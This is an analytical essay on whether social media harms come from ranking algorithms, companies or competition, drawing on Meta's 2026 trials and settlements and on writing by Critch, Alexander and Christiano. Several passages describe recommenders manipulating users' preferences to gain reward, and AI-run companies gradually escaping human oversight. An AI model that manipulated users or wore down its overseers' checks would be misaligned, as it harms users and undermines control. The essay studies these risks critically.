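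### From simulations to real feeds

These simulations show that an algorithm can learn to change people when doing so increases its reward. Whether deployed algorithms do this depends on how companies train them and on whether changing real people increases engagement.

Reinforcement learning is used outside the laboratory. Carroll and colleagues cite work led by YouTube, Meta and others, and report that it has significantly improved real-world performance. Kasirzadeh and Evans go further, writing that major platforms such as Facebook have begun integrating recommenders of this kind. They cite a 2018 Facebook paper on a general platform for reinforcement learning and a 2020 one on controlling how often users are sent something, but neither subject is the same as choosing the posts in a feed.

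Even when reinforcement learning does choose the posts, its time horizon limits what it can learn. An algorithm that maximises watch time over a single visit can learn to save a good video for later in the visit, but it has little opportunity to benefit from a change in the viewer that takes months. Facebook's "downstream MSI" predicted what people beyond the immediate reader would do with a post as it spread, not how the post would change anyone's tastes.

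Evidence that feeds change people is easier to find than evidence that algorithms select posts for that reason. X users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several issues and were more likely to keep using X as much as before. One would expect both results if the algorithm had learned that changing people's politics kept them on the platform, but also if it showed people more engaging posts and many of those happened to come from conservative activists.

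The European Commission's complaint about TikTok has the same ambiguity. A feed may show sad teenagers more videos about sadness because sadness makes them watch more. But an algorithm that considers only the next video would also do this if sad teenagers tend to watch those videos to the end.

When Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts to people's X feeds, those people became colder towards the other party but did not use X measurably more. This casts some doubt on whether a ranking algorithm has an incentive to make people hostile, since it gains nothing from their hostility if they don't use X more. However, the experiment lasted only a week, and an algorithm that optimizes for long-term use could benefit from an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

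In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The feed experiments have since measured some changes in opinions and feelings, but they were not designed to show why an algorithm chose the posts.

A company could use Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition to test whether its algorithm is tampering with users. It could train one copy of the algorithm normally and another with the long-run effects of posts on users hidden, then compare what the two would show the same people. The normal copy would be tampering if it chose posts with worse immediate prospects because of how they would change users later.

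Outsiders would find this much harder, because algorithms also show unpopular posts for an innocent reason, to learn what a new user likes. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation showed them for both reasons. Learning about a user should become less necessary as evidence accumulates, so an algorithm would be more suspicious if it kept showing disliked posts to a user it already had plenty of data on.

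### Misalignment without an agent

Many critics argue that ranking algorithms are misaligned without claiming that the algorithms plan to change anyone. Bullock and Korinek's *The problem with social media is misaligned recommendation systems, not free speech*, written when Elon Musk was trying to buy Twitter, proposes aligning these systems' objectives with broader social values. Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter*, a longer version of the same argument, contrasts media companies' public role with their private aim of making a profit. Maximising engagement serves that aim very well, but it may undermine the public goods that media companies have traditionally provided.

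The misalignment here is between the algorithm and society, not between the algorithm and its owner.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, instead starts from the user. She defines functional misalignment as a mismatch between what algorithms optimise, which is the prediction of observable behaviour, and what people want, need or value. She calls it "functional, not intended" because the systems perform as their designers meant them to. In her account, three mechanisms produce it:

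- Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so an algorithm that learns from behaviour learns mostly about impulses.
- The algorithm's choices influence what people do next, and that behaviour becomes its new training data, which amplifies small differences.
- Across millions of people, these loops produce effects that nobody chose, such as hostility between groups and a false impression of what most people think.

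Lerman uses eating disorders to show how these could combine. People pay attention to high-status individuals and copy them, so pictures of idealised bodies attract engagement. The algorithm then recommends more of them, and repeated comparison makes some viewers unhappier with their own bodies. None of this requires the algorithm to choose a picture because it will make the viewer unhappy.

The best support for her view comes from the MusicLab experiment, which used a system far simpler than a modern feed. Participants rated songs by unknown artists, in a list ordered by earlier downloads. A few songs became dominant, but they varied widely between groups that had started under identical conditions. A song's quality, measured separately, was a poor guide to its popularity. The list had no model of the listener and no way to plan. It fails the test for agency because it would have kept putting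 the most downloaded song first even if a high position had put listeners off.

Lerman goes beyond the evidence in claiming more broadly that this mismatch explains both polarisation and the decline in young people's mental health. Functional misalignment may well contribute to some of these harms, but it can't be their only source, because early Facebook made students more depressed when it had no ranked feed.

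Her account does support an important objection to calling ranking algorithms agents, which is that a system can optimise a bad measure and do a lot of damage without having goals in any strong sense. Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition is much less demanding than some others. One stricter account requires self-awareness, planning and coherent goals. A thermostat considered together with its designers passes their test, although the thermostat itself doesn't meet those stricter conditions. Passing the test doesn't show that a ranking algorithm understands people or would resist correction.

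But an algorithm can manipulate people without those abilities. The recommender that polarised its simulated users had only a record of what it had shown them and what they had clicked on, and estimates of which choice would bring the most clicks. The objection is a good reason not to describe algorithms as scheming minds, but Russell's worry remains.

The right fix also depends on whether the algorithm is using a poor measure or pursuing a goal. If it considers only the next reaction, a company can improve it by having it predict something better than clicks, such as whether users will later say a post was worth their time. If it maximises reward over months, a better measure may not be enough. Krueger and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained on human feedback could improve its score by making people easier to satisfy, in which case lowering users' expectations would raise its score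 on satisfaction surveys.

A company could avoid that by limiting how far ahead the algorithm optimizes, but the algorithm would then miss long-term benefits. Facebook's quality checks, for example, reduced activity in the first month but increased it over two years. An algorithm that optimized only for the next click could not learn about the later increase.

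## Is the company the agent?

A ranking algorithm that keeps people scrolling usually does what its owner built it to do. Many critics therefore treat it as a tool and the company as the agent. In *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, argues that Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers, so design that holds it is "the business model working as intended".

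Facebook's history mostly fits the view that the company is the agent. When the company wanted different results, it changed the algorithm. For example, it cut the weight on reshares, and it weakened the model that demoted posts "bad for the world".

A tool can still have effects its owner didn't intend, as the 2018 formula seems to have had at first. But the company kept most of that formula for years after its own staff reported the problem. An algorithm can also work against its owner's interests by optimizing for short-term engagement, as Facebook's long test without quality checks showed.

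Calling the algorithm a tool assumes that a company can want something. But a company consists of thousands of people who often disagree, and it isn't obvious that they form a single agent.

### When a group counts as an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. A group qualifies if it forms judgements about the world, has aims, and acts on both as a body. A crowd running from a fire does not qualify, because each person is acting alone.

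Their main argument is that a group's judgements can differ from those of most of its members. Suppose three executives must decide whether to remove a feature. They agree that the company should remove it if it harms teenagers and if the harm outweighs the benefits, but not otherwise. (The example is invented.)

| | Does it harm teenagers? | Would the harm outweigh the benefits? | Remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
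| Executive 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Executive 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each executive's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another. The company could vote on the first two questions and accept the conclusion that follows from them, but it would then remove a feature that two of its three executives want to keep. Or it could vote only on the last question and keep the feature, even though a majority accepts each reason for removing it.

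List and Pettit proved that this problem is general. No voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it allows members to hold any consistent set of opinions, counts all members equally, and settles every question in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone. To be consistent, a group needs some other procedure, and its conclusions then depend on that procedure as well as on what its members think.

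Meta meets the three conditions fairly clearly. It forms judgements, such as its 2019 estimate of how much of Instagram's lost time had gone to TikTok. It writes down aims as numerical targets, and it acts on them by launching or rejecting changes for billions of users.

Treating Mark Zuckerberg as the agent instead of Meta would leave out most of the company's decisions. He controls a majority of shareholder votes, and he personally refused to extend the downstream MSI change if it reduced engagement. But he can't review every experiment, and most decisions go to teams that follow the company's targets. The day before Meta settled with the states in August 2026, lawyers asked the head of Instagram in court about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teen safety, according to Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*. If his team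 did this, some employees knew things that one of Meta's most senior executives did not.

List and Pettit also argue that a group is fit to be held responsible only if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge its options, and controls which one it takes. They add that blaming a company does not excuse the people in it. An executive can be responsible for a decision that is also the company's.

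### Corporations compared with AI

In a 2017 talk, *Dude, You Broke the Future!*, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross went further and described corporations as old, slow artificial intelligences, because they are artificial and pursue goals. He compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal, and said that corporations do something similar with revenue. In an earlier blog post, *Invaders from Mars* (2010), he described them as hive organisms whose workers come and go and put the collective's aims before their own.

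If the company is the agent, that would explain how it could do harm that few of its employees want. Many people at Facebook disliked what its ranking algorithm was doing, and some proposed changes, but the company's targets still determined most of what it launched.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns about the dangers of advanced AI, disputes the general comparison between corporations and superintelligences in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the website Arbital. He accepts that corporations greatly outperform individuals at work that many people can share, such as designing an airliner. But he likens strategy to the board game Go, in which a large company could do little better than appoint its best player. He also argues that corporations think no faster than the people in them, and that outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a corporation is following.

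Yudkowsky also points out that a corporation is made up of people. Its employees may refuse to do something terrible, and its executives may give up profit because they fear prosecution. The corporation operates among governments and other companies at least as capable as it is.

Both have a point about social media. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked the documents behind the *Wall Street Journal*'s reports on Facebook, and other former employees have testified against Meta. A company that depends on people is easier to expose than a machine would be. But Yudkowsky mainly argues that corporations are not superintelligent, and an agent doesn't have to be superintelligent. Kenton and colleagues count a mouse as an agent. A company can respond to incentives and cause a lot of harm even if it is worse at strategy than its best employee.

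### The verdict in *K.G.M. v. Meta*

In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a jury examined the choices of two companies, Meta and Google's YouTube. TikTok and Snap had also been defendants but settled before the trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said she became addicted to them as a child and that this worsened her mental health problems, including anxiety, depression and a distorted view of her body.

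According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents about attracting and keeping young people. One reportedly read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13.

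The second document supports both explanations. It shows Meta comparing itself with rivals, as one would expect in a race. But Meta was so far ahead among 11-year-olds that it will struggle to argue that it had to pursue children that young to survive.

On 25 March 2026, after a seven-week trial in Los Angeles, a jury found that the companies that run Instagram and YouTube had been negligent in designing or running their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. It also found that the companies knew their platforms could be dangerous for minors and failed to warn users adequately. AP's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) reports that two of the 12 jurors consistently disagreed, but only nine had to agree.

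The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and awarded $3 million in compensation. It then found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and recommended another $3 million as punishment, split the same way. Meta's share of the total is $4.2 million. Google replied that YouTube is a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site.

Both companies asked for a new trial or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict (MyNewsLA, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The companies have since appealed, so a higher court could still reverse the verdict (650 KENI, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

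### The defence on causation

Meta blamed the plaintiff's problems on other causes, including her personal circumstances and medical history. A spokesperson said after the verdict that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". However, as The Indian Express' *Social media addiction trial* (2026) explains, California law does not require a defendant's conduct to be the only cause. The jury had to decide whether it was a substantial factor.

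This makes the verdict hard to generalise. When Braghieri and colleagues measured the effect of Facebook's arrival on colleges, it was equivalent to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. If Facebook prevented no cases, about 2 of every 27 depressed students, or 7%, would not have been depressed without it. A lawyer who knew only that a student was depressed and used Facebook could not show that Facebook had probably caused it. (The 7% does not count students who were already depressed and got worse.)

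A jury can reach a different conclusion about one person because it hears much more about her. This plaintiff started very young and described near-constant use. The jury could be right that Instagram and YouTube harmed her even if they don't harm most users, but we can't infer from its verdict how many others they have harmed.

### Can a court separate design from content?

Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology blog Techdirt, objects to the legal reasoning. A law called Section 230 has long protected American websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiff's lawyers avoided it by suing over design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and the judge told jurors to consider those features rather than particular posts.

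In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Masnick argues that nobody would become addicted to an Instagram with all the same features if every video showed paint drying, so the features do nothing without the content. He also quotes law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design and content "illusory" because the way a platform arranges posts is an editorial decision. Masnick fears that lawyers will use that distinction against small websites that cannot afford to defend themselves.

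The paint example shows that the features need interesting content to do harm, but they may still add to the harm when the content is interesting. Similarly, a slot machine has to pay out to be addictive, but the timing of its payouts also matters. A better test would keep the posts the same and change one feature. Facebook came close to this when it tested extra notifications, which raised engagement at first.

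Masnick's objection is stronger for ranking, where design and content are hard to separate because the algorithm that orders posts also determines which ones people see. But if ranking is an editorial decision, as Goldman says, somebody at the company is making it. Their argument therefore supports the view that the company is the agent, even though it may also be a good reason not to hold companies liable.

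### New Mexico and the trial against Snap

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety and enabling child sexual exploitation. The case began when the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, set up an undercover profile of a fictional 13-year-old girl. Sexually explicit material soon flooded the profile, according to The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* (2026). A New Mexico court has since ordered Meta to pay $942 million and make its platforms safer.

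Competition explains why a company would build a gripping feed better than it explains why a company would mislead parents about predators. A rival's better feed pressures a company to improve its own, but doesn't directly require it to mislead anyone. At most, a company might fear that honesty would drive its users to less honest rivals.

New Mexico also won a separate and much larger case about data privacy. The state sued in 2021, after a political consulting firm collected millions of Facebook users' data without their consent. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, after a jury found 43 million violations of the state's consumer protection laws. The violations were false or misleading statements about privacy and about efforts to combat misinformation and hate speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users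 about data privacy*. Meta plans to appeal. The penalty was not for addictive design or harm to children, so it doesn't belong in a total for those claims.

A second Los Angeles trial would have tested the claims of two more teenagers, known as S.J. and K.D.B., who blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits that they say began in childhood. YouTube and TikTok settled first. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* reports that Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. after jury selection had begun. Snap, the last remaining defendant, also settled, so no jury ruled on its conduct. The plaintiffs' lawyers announced that settlement on 2 November, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*.

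The first school district chosen for trial also settled with all the companies. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid legal costs or keep its chief executive from testifying at trial and its documents out of public view. These settlements are therefore weak evidence of whether the claims were true, and they leave *K.G.M.* as the only jury verdict so far on whether addictive design injured a particular user.

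### The states' settlement with Meta

A larger case, which California and other states brought against Meta in 2023, ended the same way. Before the trial opened in Oakland in August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused Meta of designing a dangerous product for young users, knowing it was dangerous and lying about it (*Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta*, 2026).

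Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified that the company had surveyed users about how often they came across bullying, self-harm and violence. He said it published estimates of how often posts broke its rules instead of the survey results, which created "a false impression of safety". Meta denied the states' claims and argued that social media addiction is not a formally recognised psychiatric condition.

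On 26 August, just over a week into the trial, the two sides settled. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

News reports give different totals for Meta's settlements because the totals cover different claims. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* traces the $16.7 billion figure to the child-safety settlement with most states. Adding about $459 million for older privacy claims brings the total to roughly $17.1 billion. Meta's figure of about $18 billion also includes a separate agreement with Texas. Only Florida and New Mexico stayed out of both deals.

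The settlement changes how teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram:

- They get two hours a day across both apps, unless a parent allows more. Direct messages don't count.
- Feeds are off by default from midnight to 6 am, and most notifications are silent at night and during school hours.
- The apps hide like counts by default and prompt users to take a break after 15 minutes of continuous use.
- Teenagers can choose a chronological feed and turn off autoplay.

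Meta must also do more to identify users who lie about their age, and an independent auditor will check its compliance. Most of these duties last for ten years. But Meta can keep personalised recommendations and targeted advertising, as Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?* points out. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jennifer King of Stanford University says the deal does not change infinite scroll.

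### Duties that depend on rivals

Some of Meta's duties do depend on its rivals' obligations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, stricter limits on Meta take effect only once Snap, TikTok and YouTube all have equivalent obligations, whether through settlements with the states, new laws, or voluntary adoption with certified compliance.

| | Now | Once all three rivals have equivalent obligations |
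|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each app, two hours in total |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |

A teenager who uses only Instagram would therefore lose half of her daily allowance if the rivals joined.

Meta guarantees about $12.7 billion but will pay another $5.3 billion only if rivals accept similar limits and payments. ComplexDiscovery reports that the payment condition applies only to rivals with annual profits above $10 billion. This may be why Meta's announcement names YouTube and TikTok but not the much smaller Snap.

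Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said that the framework "will only work if all our peers join us" because teenagers move easily between apps, according to NPR's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). If Instagram locks a teenager out at midnight, for example, she can open TikTok. Mahoney is giving the race account, and the evidence from app shutdowns supports it.

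But Meta would make this appeal to TikTok and YouTube whether or not it had been trapped. In both Case 1 and Case 2 of the earlier payoff tables, a company that has to restrain itself gains when its rivals must do the same. Meta's offer to pay more if they join also fits either case. Spread over ten years, $5.3 billion is $530 million a year, less than 0.3% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

Meta's position before it faced these penalties is better evidence. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Engadget that Meta's rivals had "just lost Meta as an ally" in lobbying against legislation. Meta's earlier opposition fits Case 2 better than Case 1, although a company can also oppose a law because it is badly written or covers only one state.

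Some observers suspect that the deal now suits Meta. Swift and Dinzeo write in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* (2026) that the settlement could push rivals into following the same rules while leaving Meta's recommendation business largely intact. AEI, an American think tank, lists the complaint that the settlement is "regulatory capture via litigation", in which a company uses a lawsuit to shape the rules for its industry. Meta did not choose to be sued, but it clearly tried to turn the result to its advantage.

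### What negligence shows about choice

A company is negligent if a reasonably careful company would have acted differently, so a negligence verdict implies that it had another option. The jury in *K.G.M.* also found that Meta and YouTube knew their products were dangerous, which is stronger evidence of choice because a company can be negligent without realising the danger. It also awarded punitive damages, which California allows for "malice". Malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety, so the award suggests that jurors saw more than a mistake.

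The other option may still have been expensive, but American courts have long held that a company can be negligent even if its whole industry does the same thing. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Few other tugs had radios, but the court still held the owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Buying radios would have raised the owners' costs above their competitors', but that did not excuse them.

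The *K.G.M.* jury likewise did not have to decide how many users Instagram would have lost to TikTok by being safer, or whether Meta would have welcomed a rule that also bound TikTok. A company can be negligent in either Case 1 or Case 2.

Damages can also change what companies do in both cases. Suppose a court charges each company for maximising engagement. In Case 1, any charge above 1 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. In Case 2, the charge must be above 3, because the companies gain more from the harm. So if platforms became gentler after a wave of lawsuits, either case could explain it.

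One award of this size won't have that effect. Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, so it earns its $4.2 million share of the award in about 37 minutes. But thousands of similar claims are pending. If 5,000 plaintiffs (an invented number) each won that much from Meta, it would owe $21 billion, about a third of a year's profit.

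## Can both explanations be true at once?

The verdict in *K.G.M.* leaves room for both explanations. Meta may have chosen badly, and competition may also have made it likely that any company in its position would choose the same way. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, described a way to combine these two kinds of explanation in a 2021 blog post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. ("Multipolar" describes a world in which several parties hold power instead of one.)

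### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

Critch's simplest example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the rest keep going and she catches up, so the process is robust. Whoever is in front chooses the route, but different people can lead at different times. Critch calls the process agent-agnostic because the group gets to the restaurant whoever leads.

Such a process needs something to keep it on course, which Critch calls a control loop. His main examples are stories about a future economy run by AI. In the first, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, people lose control of them, and production eventually uses up the land, water and oxygen that humans need. In the second, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In the third,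 banks automate to keep up, whereas in the first, companies stopped using them. All three stories end the same way because competitive pressure to produce rewards whoever automates fastest, whatever order automation happens in.

Critch then gives two explanations of this ending:

- *Agent-focused:* many agents together destroyed humanity. None was the main cause, but each played a significant part.
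- *Agent-agnostic:* competitive pressure to produce set off processes that gradually took control away from humans, and then their existence.

Critch says the two explanations are compatible, just as chemistry and biology are when they describe the human body, but they suggest different remedies. If platforms are treated as agents, the remedy is to give every agent a strong preference against harming people. If the harms are treated as a coordination failure, it is to reduce the pressure on the agents and find more cooperative ways for them to deal with one another. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

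He chooses not to call the process an agent because he thinks doing so would confuse more than it helped. If gentler feeds attracted more users, companies would make their feeds gentler. The market might then seem to pass the formal test for agency, even though the companies were the ones adapting. Someone who thought of the market as an agent might try to persuade or sue it, when only the companies can be persuaded or sued.

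### The idea applied to social media

Critch does not apply his idea to social media, but the spread of short video fits it well. Facebook turned away from passive viewing in 2018, but within three years it had joined Instagram and YouTube in following TikTok into short video. The control loop would be that users spend their time on the feed that best holds their attention, advertising money follows, and companies reject changes that reduce viewing time in tests.

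Part of that loop would work without any rival. A monopolist that sold advertising could run the same two-week tests and reject the same changes, and its engagement targets could stay in place as employees came and went. So evidence that the outcome doesn't depend on who is in charge doesn't show that competition between companies causes it.

One reader who praised Critch's post objected that he assumes companies always make the most efficient change, when large ones can stay inefficient for years. This objection matters more for social media than for the distant future Critch describes, because Meta is large enough to absorb small losses of users' time. Competition can therefore push companies hard in one direction and still leave the largest ones some choice.

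### "Meditations on Moloch"

Critch names *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, as a less direct forerunner. Moloch was an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* uses the name for whatever fills the world with prisons and smokestacks. Alexander reads the poem as an answer to the question, "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" He doesn't believe Moloch is real, but he likes the image because treating the system as an agent shows how little it resembles one.

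In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's monthly profit by $1, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month to run, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others notice and switch theirs off too, until nobody earns anything. Even if they sign a pact, each farmer would earn the most by breaking it while everyone else kept to it.

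This is Case 1 from the earlier payoff tables, because the farmers poison their own lake. It would be Case 2 if a river carried the waste to a village downstream instead. Each farmer would then earn $1,000 without a filter and $700 with one, so a pact would cost each of them $300. The villagers would hate the system but the farmers would not, and the answer to Alexander's question would be that the farmers perpetuate it. Social media companies resemble the farmers in Case 2 to the extent that the harm falls on users and not on the companies.

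Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on an economics blog, objects that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and suggests that things would go much better if they were only 95% selfish. Whether that is enough depends on how much the right thing costs. Suppose a 95% selfish farmer values each dollar of his neighbours' profit at 5 cents. His filter saves him $1 and saves them $999, so it is worth about $51 to him, less than the $300 it costs. He would run it only if he valued each of their dollars at about 30 cents. But if the filter cost only $50, he would run it.

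"Moloch" can also become a name for anything that goes wrong. *Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue that mocks this habit, invents a second god who stands for lack of technology. Better technology would solve most problems, but blaming Mot for them explains very little, and one speaker asks why blaming Moloch is any better. A useful answer has to identify the pressure and what would happen without it, as the fish-farm example does.

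### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), replied in the comments on Critch's post. He agreed that competition would make companies produce a lot and reinvest most of what they earned, but said it would not determine what happened to the proceeds. A company whose software served its shareholders could compete as hard as any other and then use its wealth for their benefit, including to keep them supplied with food and air. If the shareholders ended up with nothing, he argued, the software was not serving them, so the story still depended on misalignment.

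Critch answered that company boards would give up control step by step. Checking the software's decisions takes time, so each board would check less often to keep up with the others, even though it would prefer that they all slow down. Christiano replied that software that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misalignment.

They disagree partly about a word. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, so a fairly well-aligned system can become a little less aligned with each concession to speed. They also disagree about how much a company that cares about people would fall behind. Christiano thinks it would fall behind very slowly. He imagines that on average people save 99% of their income while one person saves 95%, and estimates that her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.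 (With continuous growth and equal returns, the loss is nearer a third, which helps his argument.)

The people harmed by social media are mostly users, not the companies' owners. Companies could compete for decades and harm users the whole time without failing their owners. Christiano's argument therefore gives users little reason to expect protection unless companies also care about them.

If companies did care about users, his argument suggests that their ability to show restraint would depend on how much they lost by it. A caring company could easily survive a loss as small as the one YouTube took when it demoted trashy videos, but it might struggle to keep up with its rivals after switching to a largely chronological feed.

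Another commenter pointed out that raising a company's share price is not the same as benefiting its shareholders. For example, a parent whose pension fund holds Meta shares may gain financially from the same feed that keeps her daughter awake.

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he described as similar to Critch's in many ways. He presented it as a failure of alignment, whereas Critch had emphasised coordination. Rohin Shah commented, and Critch agreed, that both failures made the stories more plausible, and that the stories would no longer seem very likely if either were missing.

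### Dividing the blame between two causes

Ichihashi and Kim's model gives a worked example of a harm that requires both competitive pressure and a harmful objective. Competitive pressure here means that a rival platform exists. A harmful objective means that the company earns more when people spend more time on its platform, which isn't true of a company that charges a fixed subscription. The table shows how addictive platforms become when users have little time to spare, using the same formulas and time cap as before.

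| | Subscription | Paid for attention |
|---|---|---|
| One platform | 0 | 0 |
| Two rival platforms | 0 | 0.070 |

Platforms are addictive only in the bottom right cell, where both causes are present. The 0.070 can't be divided between the causes, because each one's share depends on which is introduced first, and the model gives no basis for choosing an order. If a rival joins a single subscription platform, addictiveness stays at zero. It rises to 0.070 when both platforms then start earning money from attention, so the objective seems to be responsible for all of it. But if the single platform changes its objective first, addictiveness stays at zero until the rival arrives, and competition seems to be responsible for all of it.

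One could average the two orders, which gives each cause half. This is called the Shapley value, and Critch mentions it in the comments as one way to say what an outcome is "mostly because of". But the shares depend on how we count the causes. Suppose we split competitive pressure into two conditions, that a rival exists and that users can easily move their time to it. With the other cause, that makes three necessary conditions, so each gets a third, and competition's total share rises from a half to two-thirds even though nothing about the platforms has changed.

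We can calculate how much harm would remain if we removed either cause. Addictiveness falls from 0.070 to 0 without the rival, and it also falls to 0 with subscriptions. Each change alone removes all of the harm, so these effects can't be shares of blame, which would have to add up to 100%, but both predictions can be true. A government could choose whichever change was cheaper or had fewer side effects.

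The effect of removing a cause, such as rivalry between two platforms, depends on how one removes it. When users have plenty of spare time, closing one platform would raise addictiveness from 0.207 to 0.307, but putting both under one owner would lower it to 0.

The figure of 0.307 also shows that a harmful objective can be enough to cause harm without competition. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked Liv Boeree, a former poker player who has popularised the idea of Moloch, whether it applies to a single party. She said people disagree, but she prefers to keep the word for competitive systems for simplicity. By her definition, the monopolist's platform is not a case of Moloch, although it is the most addictive in the example.

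Pressure can also do harm when nobody has a harmful objective. Alexander imagines a country with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens obey, even though they hate it. The students who used TikTok only because others did were in a much milder version of this trap, which could exist even if the company did nothing to encourage it.

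Sometimes either cause is enough to produce the harm on its own. Suppose Facebook feared losing users to a rival and also had internal targets that ruled out any loss of engagement, and either would have been enough to make it refuse to extend the downstream MSI change. Removing only the rival or changing only the targets would then not have changed its decision. Someone who tested only one of these remedies might wrongly conclude that the cause it addressed was harmless.

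### Does blaming the system excuse the people in it?

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum said *Meditations on Moloch* had changed how they saw the world, because so much of what is wrong is "the fault of no one". This idea worries people who want to hold companies accountable, because an executive who approves a harmful feature can say that the market forced her to and that her replacement would have done the same.

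Critch's account doesn't support that excuse. His agent-focused explanation gives each participant a significant part in the outcome. For example, a walker who isn't leading the group still chooses to go to the restaurant. His agent-agnostic explanation addresses why the outcome was likely, not whether anyone acted well.

The claim that somebody else would have done it is often true, but it is a weak excuse. If five companies offer the same harmful feed and users would move to the other four when one closes, each company can say that its own closure would achieve little. If that excused one company, it would excuse all five. The removal test is therefore useful for finding what would reduce the harm, but it is a poor guide to who is to blame.

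A better test of blame is whether the company knew about the harm and what it would have lost by acting differently. The citizens in Alexander's imaginary country have a good excuse because refusing would mean death, whereas the tug owners in *T.J. Hooper* had a poor one because a radio was affordable. Facebook's refusal to extend the downstream MSI change is closer to the tug owners' case, because the company knew about the harm and had a partial remedy. Meta has a better excuse for adding short video to Instagram, because refusing alone would have been difficult. But that pressure would not excuse making the feed more gripping than competition required, or misleading people about the feed's dangers.

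People may also want a culprit for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *B.S. Jobs and the Coming Crisis of Meaning*, in The New Atlantis, suggests that being pushed around feels worse when nobody seems to be doing it. That would help explain why people find explanations without a culprit unsatisfying, but it is no reason to think those explanations are false.

### Would another company do the same?

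Critch's main concern is the opposite mistake. He warns that fixing or shutting down one company may not stop a process that others can continue, and may even be harder than changing the conditions they all face. He says it can be easier to persuade a whole group not to go to the restaurant than to persuade one person to stay behind.

Governments have twice removed or replaced a company without changing those conditions. India banned TikTok, and much of its users' time went to other feeds. The United States forced a change in control of TikTok's American business, but if the new owners also earn money from attention, they have much the same reasons as ByteDance to keep the app gripping.

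But the same process does not drive every harm equally. Facebook changed how it ranked political posts in 2021 without waiting for its rivals. Pressure on one company can work when that company is free to act alone. A change of owner could also help, because a new owner with different goals might use that freedom differently.

Blaming one company can also change the conditions all companies face, if its rivals expect courts to treat them the same way. A single penalty that the rivals regard as bad luck would have much less effect.

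The states' settlement with Meta combines the two approaches. It began with accusations about one company's conduct, but some of its limits become stricter only if Meta's rivals accept similar ones.
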